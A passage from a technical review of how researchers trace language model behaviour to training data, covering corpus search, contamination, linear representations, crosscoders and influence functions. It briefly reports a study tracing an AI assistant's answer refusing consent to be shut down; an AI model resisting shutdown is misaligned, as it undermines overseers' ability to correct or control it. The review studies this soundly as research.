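Short matches also arise by chance. Barmina and colleagues took sentences that were not in the training data and found the longest part of each that did appear there. These parts averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and the longest was 49. The researchers therefore counted only matches of 50 tokens or more as signs of copying. They cite a test by Cooper and colleagues that supports a high threshold. It measured how often OLMo 2 32B produced the exact continuation of texts inside and outside its training data. For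 10-token continuations, the rate for outside texts was about a quarter of the rate for training texts. For 50-token continuations, it was 0.02%, compared with 0.74% for training texts. By this standard, none of the three examples in *OLMoTrace* is long enough to rule out coincidence.

An exact search also misses paraphrases. If the model writes "Paris is the capital of France", the search will not find "France's capital, Paris", even though the model might have learned the fact from that phrase.

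The tool's main limitation for interpretability is that it traces the words a model writes, not the model's features. A text search can therefore deliver only part of the "full traceability back to training data" that Ai2 promised when it announced Olmo 3. For example, when an induction head continues a sequence of random tokens, a search for the output would find no long match, even though the head formed during training. For a feature with a narrower meaning, such as one for the Space Needle, a search for the outputs it promotes would find training texts about the tower, but would not show which of them produced the feature.

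### Telling copied text from new text

Even if a search cannot explain a feature, it can help rule out the simplest explanation of a behaviour, that the model is reciting its training text. To test how often models recite, Barmina and colleagues generated 200,000 texts and searched the training corpora for every one. They used Comma, a Danish model built from Comma, and Olmo 3 32B, all before post-training.

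When the team prompted the models with ordinary sentences, between 0.4% and 2.8% of the outputs contained a copied run of at least 50 tokens. When the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document, the rate rose to between 9% and 13.6%. With no prompt at all, Olmo 3 produced a long copied run in 41% of its outputs. Of the 100 that the team inspected, 72 were coding exercises or other code.

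How often a model recites therefore depends heavily on the prompt, so anyone who wants to show that a behaviour is not recitation should search the outputs from the experiment that produced it. These rates may also not apply to chat models, because post-training could raise or lower them.

Searching the whole corpus found long matches that checking only the expected source would have missed. When the prompt came from a training document, only 1.0–2.2% of outputs continued that document correctly, and most of the long matches came from other documents. Long matches also tend to have many possible sources. In Dolma 3, the opening of a typical long match occurred between 18 and 71 times, depending on the type of prompt. So although a long match is good evidence that the model copied, it doesn't show which copy the model learned from.

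*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies the same approach to moral judgements. It traces OLMo 2's answers in several languages and finds little overlap with the training data. Of the tokens that do match, 86% are in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The paper presents this as evidence that the model does not simply repeat memorised moral decisions. The low overall overlap supports that claim, but the 1% figure adds little. A decision may be only a word or two long, so decisions would make up a tiny share of the matching tokens even if the model had memorised all of them.

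To index Dolma 3 for these searches, Barmina and colleagues needed 52 terabytes of disk space and between 60,000 and 70,000 processor hours. They also had to rebuild the tracing program from its published description, because they found that Ai2 had released only the code for querying the index.

### Showing that a text was never in the data

A text search is most conclusive when it finds nothing, because a model cannot have memorised a string that appears nowhere in its training data. Only people who can search all the data from every stage of training can establish that a string is absent.

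Assuming that a text is absent from the training data without checking is risky. Barmina and colleagues wanted everyday sentences that Olmo 3 had not seen, and took 2,000 from a collection written by volunteers. They had to discard 826 because the exact sentence was in Dolma 3.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) studies how OLMo 2 handles false beliefs. In a typical test item, Ed leaves his keys in the hall, and Seana moves them to the study while he isn't looking. The model has to predict where Ed thinks the keys are. In the "true belief" version, Ed watches her move them. The team used 192 variants of such stories. They wanted to be sure that the model had not memorised the answers, and for this they relied on a claim about what was absent from its training data.

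They searched 437,000 post-training examples for the stories and their questions and found no matches. Their check of the pretraining data was less direct. They set aside sources that seemed unlikely to contain the stories, such as Wikipedia, code and academic papers, and looked up the test's known web addresses in Common Crawl's index. The index listed seven captures of those pages, but none contained the stories, because the pages load their content with a script that the crawler did not run.

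They say they are certain that the items are not in any of the training data. That seems justified for the post-training data, at least for exact copies, but it is too strong for the pretraining data, because someone could have copied a story to another address or quoted it in a paper. OLMoTrace already had an index of the same pretraining data, and 192 lookups would take seconds at infini-gram's usual speed.

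Developers of benchmarks face the same problem on a larger scale, since a model may score well on a test because the questions were in its training data. This is known as *contamination*. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched 46 terabytes of text for questions from 24 benchmarks. They cut each test item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at every word, and calculated

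$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of pieces found in the corpus}}{\text{total number of pieces}}$$

They call an item "clean" if $\eta$ is below 20%, "dirty" if it is at least 80%, and "suspicious" in between. If an item has 40 pieces and the corpus contains 34 of them, $\eta$ is 85% and the item is dirty. Small edits have little effect on $\eta$, because changing a word changes only the pieces that include it.

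For one corpus, up to 40% of the items in SQuAD, a reading test, were dirty. This figure may overstate the problem, because for reading tests Xu and colleagues searched for the passages rather than the questions, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. Training on that corpus would expose a model to many of the passages, but not necessarily to the questions and answers.

Developers try to remove test questions before training, with mixed success. Ettinger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's midtraining data for short runs of tokens that also occur in benchmarks, and removed the matches. They focused on midtraining because earlier studies suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. But in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies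 of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. Ai2 has since corrected the error. Even when a developer says it has cleaned its data, the data still needs to be searched, and outsiders could do that here only because Ai2 had published it.

An exact search can also miss a slightly altered question. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) built a search that allows words to be added, left out or replaced with similar ones. They searched a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens for 2,564 benchmark questions. The exact search flagged 338, and the looser search flagged 36 more, 29 of which proved on inspection to be real matches. One question was to find the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus contains the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by the solution. The looser search still compares individual words, so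 it cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

Complete rewordings are far more common. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that pose the same task as a test item in different words, or a more general task that includes it. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for passages of similar meaning, and used a language model to judge the candidates. They found at least one such example for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these examples.

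The MBPP result is less alarming given that any large collection of code will include textbook exercises such as flattening a nested list. But when the team trained models on reworded items from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at a realistic rate, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on *other* items from the same benchmark. So contamination may raise a model's score even on questions that have no counterpart in its training data.

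This weakens what Kouwenhoven and colleagues can conclude from the absence of their 192 stories from the training text. The stories closely follow the Sally-Anne test, a famous child psychology experiment that many web pages describe. The researchers accept that OLMo 2 may have learned the general pattern, and their results suggest that it did. When the question was about where Ed "thinks" the keys are, the 32-billion-parameter base model got 98% of the false-belief items right but only 35% of the true-belief items. It seems to have learned that stories that mention what someone "thinks" are usually about a mistake.

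The team then found a direction in the activations of a smaller OLMo 2 model that corresponds to this use of "thinks". When they added it to the model's activations on stories whose question did not contain the word, the model gave more correct answers for false-belief stories but fewer for the matching true-belief stories. They suggest that the direction reflects how people often use the word, to mark a belief that differs from the facts. Testing this idea would require counting how often "thinks" introduces false and true beliefs in OLMo's corpus, which a search for particular sentences cannot do.

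## Comparing corpus counts with a model's internal representations

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied whether training data statistics explain how OLMo represents facts such as "the capital of France is Paris". They counted how often the two names occur together in the training data and measured how close to linear the model's mapping from one to the other is.

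### Replacing many layers with one straight line

Each fact has a subject (France), a relation (capital city) and an object (Paris). When a model reads "The capital of France is", its activations at "France" in a middle layer are a long list of numbers, $s$. Its activations at the last word in the final layer are another list, $o$, which determines the next token. Many layers of complicated computation lie between the two. A *linear relational embedding* (LRE) replaces all of them with

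$$o \approx Ws + b$$

where $W$ is a table of numbers and $b$ is a fixed list. The same $W$ and $b$ have to work for every country. If they do, researchers call the relation *linear* in that model.

To calculate $W$ and $b$, Merullo and colleagues took eight example subjects for each relation. For each example $s_i$, they worked out how much every number in $o$ would change if a number in $s_i$ changed slightly. This table of slopes is the Jacobian, $J_i$. With $F$ for the model's real computation, the formulas are

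$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right)$$

Suppose that $s$ and $o$ were single numbers, and that the model turned 2 into 7 with a slope of 3 at that point. Then $b$ would be 7 − 3 × 2 = 1, and the line $3s + 1$ would predict 10 for a subject at 3. The approximation is good if the model's real output there is also close to 10. (In practice the slopes come out too small, so researchers also multiply $W$ by a constant.)

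Two scores measure how well an LRE works. *Faithfulness* is the share of subjects for which it gives the same next token as the model. If the model wrongly answers "Sydney" for Australia, a faithful LRE does too. *Causality* is the share of edits, calculated by using the LRE in reverse, that make the model produce the intended answer. For example, to make the model answer "Lisbon" for France, a researcher calculates from $W$ how $s$ would have to change, edits the activations at "France" accordingly, and lets the model finish.

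Merullo and colleagues relied mainly on causality because early checkpoints often give the same answer for nearly every input, which inflates their faithfulness scores. They also dropped the relation between landmarks and their continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica.

Some relations are much more linear than others. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which applied LREs to language models, reports tests on GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters. GPT-J gave the correct chief executive for 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of these answers. So a model can answer correctly without storing the facts in this simple form. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the difference between relations came from how often the training text mentions the facts.

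### Counting what the model had read so far

"On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models" counts how often the names of subjects and objects appear together in the same training sequence. The search covered 10,488 subjects and objects in about 2 trillion tokens of Dolma, and took about a day on 900 processors. It went through the batches in training order, so the counts show how often "France" and "Paris" had appeared together in OLMo's training data by any given checkpoint. An index of the whole corpus, such as infini-gram's, gives only the final total.

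For GPT-J they did not have the exact batches, so they used the tools from *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), known as WIMBD, which count and search for terms in whole corpora, including Dolma and the Pile. WIMBD counts two names as co-occurring if they are anywhere in the same document. If a long article mentions France at the beginning and Paris only at the end, and the training code cuts it into three sequences, WIMBD counts one co-occurrence and the batch search counts none. (A sequence can also contain the end of one document and the start of another, which would add a few accidental pairs to the batch count.)

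The batch counts for the finished OLMo model differ little from WIMBD's. The two sets of counts fall almost exactly on a line when plotted against each other, with a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 0.94. The text of the corpus is therefore nearly enough to estimate the counts for a finished model, and the order of the batches is needed only to follow the counts through training.

Two names can appear together in a document that doesn't state the fact linking them. An article about a Paris fashion show, for example, may mention France without saying that Paris is the capital. Merullo and colleagues cite earlier work that found co-occurrence to be a good proxy for the fact being stated. But in *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) examined documents from OLMo 2's training data that contained both names, and found that most were broadly relevant but only a fraction could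 be used to answer the factual question. It's safer to read the counts as a measure of how often the two names appeared together in training than of how often the fact was stated.

### Common pairs have more linear relations

In the OLMo models, the causality of a relation correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times its subjects and objects occurred together. The correlations with the counts of subjects alone and objects alone were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. How often the two names appear together therefore seems to matter beyond how common each one is.

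The team called a relation nearly perfectly linear if its causality was above 0.9. Relations typically reached this level once their pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The smaller OLMo model may need more examples because of its size, but the team acknowledges that three models are too few to establish this.

These thresholds are averages over a whole relation. A relation with 100 pairs would reach an average of 1,000 if one pair occurred 100,000 times and the others never did. The thresholds therefore don't imply that a model needs 1,000 occurrences of any particular fact. Some relations below the threshold were also linear.

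Merullo and colleagues used the batch counts to separate the effect of frequency from that of training length. They tested eight checkpoints of OLMo, the first after 41 billion tokens, or about 2% of the total. Relations whose pairs were already common enough by then were very likely to be linear, while some rare ones were still not linear at the end of training. The final checkpoint and total counts alone would not have shown whether the common relations needed all 2 trillion tokens to become linear.

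The clearest exception to the usual link between accuracy and linearity is the relation between a star and its constellation. OLMo-7B answered 84% of these questions correctly when given five examples first, but the causality score was only 44%. Each star and its constellation co-occurred only about 21 times on average in the whole training set, so the model evidently learned most of the answers from very little text and uses some method that an LRE does not capture. During training, linear structure also sometimes developed before accuracy. At one checkpoint, the relation between a food and its country had a causality of 65% but an accuracy of only 42%.

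For eight relations that involve common sense, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation was only 0.42. Counting names works less well here because text can teach a model what a historian does without using the phrase "researching history", the subject the team had to count.

### Does frequency make a relation linear?

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) places the work of Merullo and colleagues among attempts to find the conditions that determine when linear representations arise. "Determine" is stronger than the evidence allows. Merullo and colleagues could not afford to pretrain the models again with different counts, so they say they cannot draw causal conclusions.

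The checkpoint results rule out longer training alone as the reason relations become linear, but differences between the relations themselves could still explain it. Relations about countries tend to have high counts, but countries are also few in number and appear in every kind of text. Relations about people's mothers involve hundreds of names, many of them obscure. With only 24 relations, it is hard to separate the effect of frequency from the effects of other differences between them, and testing more checkpoints doesn't help because they all involve the same 24 relations.

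A more recent result suggests what one of those other differences might be. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) studied 28 relations in Olmo 3 7B. An LRE matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for capital cities and 7.5% of the time for people's fathers. They gave the model a neutral prompt, "France is known for", and estimated which words the activations at "France" made more likely. Then they checked how high "Paris", the model's answer to the capital question, ranked among those words. This score uses no information about capitals, yet across the relations it had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. They conclude that a relation is linear to the extent that the activations at the subject already make the answer more likely.

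This explanation and the one based on frequency could both be true. If the training text often mentions Paris near France, the activations at "France" may come to favour "Paris", and that could make the relation linear. But two names might also co-occur thousands of times in passing without either becoming something the other is known for, and then the two explanations would make different predictions.

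Rohweder and colleagues also found that faithfulness depends on how many answers are possible. The relation between a first name and its gender was 29 percentage points more faithful than their score predicted, probably because there are only two possible answers. Since the method uses only the first token of an answer, "University" counted as the model's answer for 54 of the 91 people in a relation about where they studied. A high faithfulness score for that relation is therefore weak evidence that the model knows where each person studied.

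A direct test would be to change the number of co-occurrences and train again. Nadkarni and colleagues did this with early batches of OLMo 2's data, and the model learned fewer of the facts whose co-occurrences they removed, though it still learned many. They measured the model's answers, not LREs, so frequency could still help a model learn a fact while something else makes the relation linear.

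### Estimating the counts for a model with closed data

A correlation can be useful for prediction even if it is not causal. Merullo and colleagues asked whether someone could use LREs in an open-weight model to estimate how often a name occurred in its unpublished training data.

They trained a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees (here 100), on names whose counts they knew. One version received only the language model's accuracy on a fact and the probability it assigned to the right answer. The other also received the LRE scores. They tested each version on relations it had not been trained on, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count. For counts of objects in OLMo-7B, the version with LRE scores was right about 70% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points more than the version without them.

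Then they trained the program on one model and tested it on the other, as if the second model's corpus were closed. They adjusted only for the total number of tokens each model had been trained on.

| Count to predict | Model tested | With LRE scores | With probability and accuracy | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
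| Subject with object | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject with object | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

LRE scores clearly helped predict object counts for GPT-J. For co-occurrence counts in OLMo-7B, they were no better than guessing the average, which does well because most of the counts are similar. This is disappointing because co-occurrence is the count most closely related to linearity. The figures also vary by around ten percentage points between runs.

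Some predictions were close. For the Pile, the program used the relation between a landmark and its country to predict about 3.0 million occurrences of "Australia", and the actual count was 3.6 million. Others were far off, such as the 974,550 occurrences it predicted for the constellation Boötes, which occurs 2,817 times. For Princess Diana, it predicted 5,826 occurrences when the subject was Prince William and 131 when the subject was Prince Harry. These two predictions should have matched, because they were for the same name in the same corpus, where it occurs 27,094 times.

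The method might help someone judge whether a closed corpus contains a lot of text about a subject, if they average over many names. It can't show which documents the text came from. It also depends on open data, because the program has to learn the relationship from a model whose counts are known. It's unclear whether the method would work for a much newer model, because the team tested it only between OLMo-7B and GPT-J.

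### Following features through training

Merullo and colleagues could choose their relations in advance because people already have lists of countries and capitals. No such list exists for most of what a model learns. Researchers can instead find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but if they train a separate SAE for each checkpoint, feature 500 in one may be unrelated to feature 500 in the next.

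A *crosscoder* avoids this by using one dictionary for several checkpoints. For a token $x$, each checkpoint $c$ has its own activations $a_c(x)$. The crosscoder combines them into one list of feature strengths, $f(x)$, and then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c E_c\,a_c(x) + e\Big), \qquad \hat{a}_c(x) = D_c\,f(x) + d_c$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of $D_c$ is the direction of one feature at checkpoint $c$. Training penalises long columns, so a feature's column shrinks at any checkpoint it doesn't help reconstruct. A feature whose column has length 0 at the first checkpoint, 0.1 at the second and 0.9 at the third probably formed mostly between the second and the third.

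In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the models were mainly learning how common each word is and which words tend to follow which.

More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31 across 100 features that a language model had rated for complexity). In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared first, mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that respond to a repeated pattern mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This is later than the work of Olsson and colleagues would suggest, since they found that induction heads form 1–2% of the way through training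 in large models. But the two teams tested for different things, and an attention head may be able to copy well before the model has many separate features for repeated text.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied when features start to matter for a task. Their main task was grammatical agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. At three checkpoints, they estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the model's preference for the right verb. They then divided a feature's effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its three effects. A feature with scores of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 matters almost only at the last checkpoint.

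Those were the scores of a feature for prepositions in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, at checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature for the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans", had most of its effect at the first checkpoint. By the second, the model also had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers". So the model seems to have started with particular word endings and moved on to grammatical categories. The features kept changing after accuracy on the task had levelled off. In an OLMo model of about the same size, more abstract features were still appearing late in a training run of 3 trillion tokens.

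They also studied BLOOM, a multilingual model. After 6 billion tokens of training, it had a feature that responded to main verbs only in English. Later checkpoints had more features that worked across languages, including one for relative pronouns such as "that" and "que". By the end of training, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared many of the features that mattered for agreement, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

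Some of these dates may be slightly off, because a feature can affect an answer only through the model's final layer of weights, which turns activations into predictions and is itself still being trained. *Learning to Read Out* found that in Pythia this layer reorganises between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 1.1 and 3.4 billion tokens. This period falls almost exactly between the first two Pythia checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues compared. A feature that seems to become important in that period may have existed earlier, before the final layer could use it.

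### How much the crosscoder studies needed the training data

A crosscoder needs text to run through the model, but not necessarily the text the model was trained on. Ge and colleagues used 800 million tokens from SlimPajama, a public corpus, although Pythia was trained on the Pile. They also used SlimPajama to check what the models had learned about word frequencies. SlimPajama is probably good enough for the general pattern, but the Pile would have been a better standard because the models were learning its frequencies.

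Bayazit and colleagues sampled 400 million tokens from the Pile for Pythia and from Dolma for OLMo. For BLOOM they used a different web corpus with a similar mix of languages, and the method still worked. *Learning to Read Out* fitted a crosscoder directly to the weights of the final layer, a step that needed no text.

All three studies needed the checkpoints. Neither Ge's team nor Bayazit's examined what text the model was trained on between the checkpoint where a feature was missing and the one where it appeared. With Pythia or OLMo, they could have counted, for example, how many plural nouns referring to people had occurred in the training data by each checkpoint and compared that count with the strength of the corresponding feature, much as Merullo and colleagues did for facts.

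### Different dictionaries contain different features

Anyone who tried this would have to choose which features to trace, and the features an SAE finds depend partly on the random seed used to train it. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained from different seeds by pairing each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction) in both the encoder, which detects features, and the decoder, which reconstructs the activations.

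SAEs trained on a small Pythia model shared 42% of their features, compared with 30% for Llama 3 8B. The Pythia SAEs were trained on the Pile, with the same text in the same order, so access to the original training data does not ensure that SAEs learn the same features. Adding more SAEs increased the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight.

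Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted quite reliably where it would be active. Its closest partner in the second SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher using the first SAE might count the court citations in the Pile and conclude that those citations had produced this feature, while a researcher using the second would find no such feature to explain. The model is the same in both cases, and it may well represent court citations in a way that the second SAE divides among several other features.

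SAEs with larger dictionaries shared fewer features, while longer training increased the overlap. An older type of SAE was more consistent than the newer type that Paulo and Belrose mainly used. Features that were active more often were more likely to be shared, so the rare, specific features that would be easiest to connect with particular documents are also the least likely to reappear.

Crosscoders solve the problem of matching features between checkpoints, but their training also starts from random values. Bayazit and colleagues trained theirs with three seeds, and all of them reconstructed the activations well. Two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well with different features, so this result does not show that the "-ans" feature would appear again with another seed.

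Results about whole dictionaries seem to be more reliable, though not always. *Learning to Read Out* fitted 21 dictionaries to Pythia, and 20 of them gave the same period for the reorganisation of the final layer, while the other gave the adjacent one. But in one model, the share of features that peaked early and then faded fell from 24% to 0.02% when the paper excluded checkpoints before step 256.

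This problem affects LREs less because the researcher chooses the relation before looking at the model. The same approach could work for other properties. To study court citations, a researcher could first collect examples, then test how well each checkpoint's activations distinguish them from other text, and compare the results with counts from the corpus. For features that nobody thought of in advance, a reasonable precaution is to train several dictionaries and trace only the features that appear in most of them.

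## Estimating which documents influenced a model's answers

Corpus counts can show that "France" and "Paris" often occur together in the training text, but not which documents led the model to answer "Paris". Retraining the model without each of a billion documents in turn would take too much computation, so researchers use an *influence function* to estimate from the finished model how removing a document would change the answer.

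### How the estimate works

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this technique from statistics into deep learning. Instead of removing a document $z$, they consider what would happen if it counted very slightly more in training. With $n$ documents, and $L$ for the loss on a document, training would then minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

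Suppose that training without the extra term has already reached the lowest average loss. The slope of the average loss is zero there. The extra term adds a slope of $\varepsilon\nabla L(z)$, so the lowest point moves. If the weights move by $\Delta$, the slope of the average loss changes by about $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, a table of how quickly the slope for each weight changes as every other weight changes. The new lowest point is where the two slopes cancel:

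$$H\Delta + \varepsilon\nabla L(z) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Removing the document altogether means setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/n$. To find the effect on a particular question and answer, $q$, we multiply the movement of the weights by the slope of the loss on $q$:

$$\text{change in } L(q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

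The *training gradient* $\nabla L(z)$ describes how the document pulls on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the weights, which is small in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrains them. The *test gradient* $\nabla L(q)$ describes how much that change affects the answer. If the result is positive, the answer would be less likely without the document.

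For example, a model with a single weight, $\theta$, might be trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 to minimise the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\theta)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 3. The gradient for 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 6 will change $\theta$ by ¼ × (−3) = −0.75. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the real change is −1. The estimate is too small because the Hessian still includes the curvature that 6 contributed. For $n$ numbers, it is too small by $1/n$ of the real change, which would hardly matter with a billion documents.

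Now suppose we test this model on 5. The test gradient is 3 − 5 = −2, so removing 6 should change the loss by (−2) × (−0.75) = 1.5. The same calculation for 1 gives −1. The real changes are 2.5 and −1.11. The estimates correctly show that 6 is helpful and 1 is harmful, but they understate both effects.

The formula can use quantities other than the loss. *Concept Influence* uses a direction in the model's activations, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applies influence functions to single parts of a model, such as attention heads.

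### Approximating the Hessian

Leaving out the Hessian makes the calculation much easier but can give the wrong answer. Koh and Liang tried this with a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a given 7, but many of those images turned out to be harmful when the Hessian was included.

For a language model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has 49 billion billion entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by approximating the product $H^{-1}\nabla L(q)$ step by step. In a large model this can take thousands of steps, and each step takes about as much computation as a gradient.

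A cheaper method, K-FAC, treats each layer separately. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 281 trillion entries. K-FAC replaces these with two tables of 4,096 by 4,096, one for how the layer's inputs vary together ($A$) and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together ($S$):

$$H_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad H_{\text{layer}}^{-1} \approx A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$$

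The symbol $\otimes$ means that each entry of the large table is the product of one entry from $A$ and one from $S$. These two tables have about 34 million entries in total, and a computer can invert them separately. The approximation assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to its output gradients, which is only roughly true. *EK-FAC* (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) partly corrects the resulting error. It keeps the directions that the two tables define but measures the curvature along each direction from the data, which requires another pass through the training text.

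It's unclear how much EK-FAC's correction to K-FAC helps. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) found EK-FAC about as accurate as the older step-by-step method and far faster. But *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found no clear improvement over plain K-FAC and used the simpler K-FAC.

### Who could search the training data

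Koh and Liang worked with public images and models small enough to retrain. For one misclassified digit, they took the 500 most influential training images and retrained a simple classifier without each one in turn. The actual changes in loss closely matched their estimates.

Grosse and colleagues worked at Anthropic, so they could search pretraining data that outsiders cannot see. They studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, they traced an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. One, about a coalition government, contained the words "continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science fiction novel in which a ship's computer seems lonely and asks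 why the crew must leave. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert.

In the study, influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that typical answers don't come from memorising a handful of texts. A passage's influence also fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the answer's. For example, a sentence that mentions Paris before France might have almost no estimated influence on an answer that mentions France first.

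Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two models from Cohere. They scored documents containing 2.5 billion pretraining tokens for their influence on the models' answers. For simple mathematical problems, the same documents tended to be influential across different questions of one type, and these often showed how to solve such problems with a formula or code. For factual questions, the influential documents differed from one question to the next. Checking these results would require Cohere's documents as well as the models, and Cohere does not publish its pretraining data.

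TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, was a step towards work that others can check. They trained their model on the public C4 corpus and scored all 365 million of its passages. They also released a tool for browsing the results. TrackStar compares two gradients after several corrections:

$$\text{score}(z,q) = \frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}, \qquad G(z) = R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

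Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ shrinks the gradients of weights whose gradients are always large. $P$ compresses the billions of numbers that remain into 65,536 random combinations of them. $R^{-1/2}$ replaces the inverse Hessian and reduces whatever many passages or questions have in common, such as the wording of the question template. Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients stops long documents from dominating. The compression doesn't depend on the question, so the team had to process each passage only once. The resulting index still took up 87 terabytes.

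### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, the keyword formula that OLMoTrace also uses, and with Gecko, which searches for passages of similar meaning. For 5,415 facts, they checked whether any of each method's top ten passages stated the fact. They also measured how much one extra training step on each passage changed the probability of the correct answer.

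| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised its probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose. So poor keyword matching alone doesn't explain why BM25's passages had a weaker effect. But one extra step at the end of training may favour methods that use the finished model's gradients.

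The retrieved passages suggest several reasons for the difference. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about another man named Alemayehu, so the model may have guessed the city from the name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results were plainly noise, such as an advertisement for a podcast about comics, which was the top passage for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

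Very common facts are also hard to trace because a model probably learns them early, such as that Munich is in Germany, and by the end of training another sentence stating them barely changes the weights. The top passage for the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. An older method, TracIn, adds up gradient comparisons from several checkpoints, which might recover some of this early learning if the developers have released the checkpoints.

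### Where does Olmo 3's social reasoning come from?

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, a Georgia Tech-led team (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applied TrackStar to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to learn which kinds of text help a model understand people's feelings and intentions. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* explains that tracing this ability to specific documents requires confirming that the model trained on them. TrackStar's formula can score any text, including text the model has never seen, so a high score alone doesn't identify a source.

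After removing duplicates, the team had 1.26 billion documents from Dolma 3. Classifiers sorted the 1.1 billion web pages and converted PDFs into 576 categories, each combining one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. The team left out the code, mathematics, arXiv and Wikipedia collections because the categories did not suit those documents. It then sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, for a total of 5,678,621.

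The four benchmarks were SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations; ARC-Challenge, which contains science problems; and the social science and STEM parts of MMLU. For each benchmark, the team averaged the influence of the documents in each category and expressed it in standard deviations from the average category. They computed the document gradients with the base model and the question gradients with the instruction-following version, which handles the question format better.

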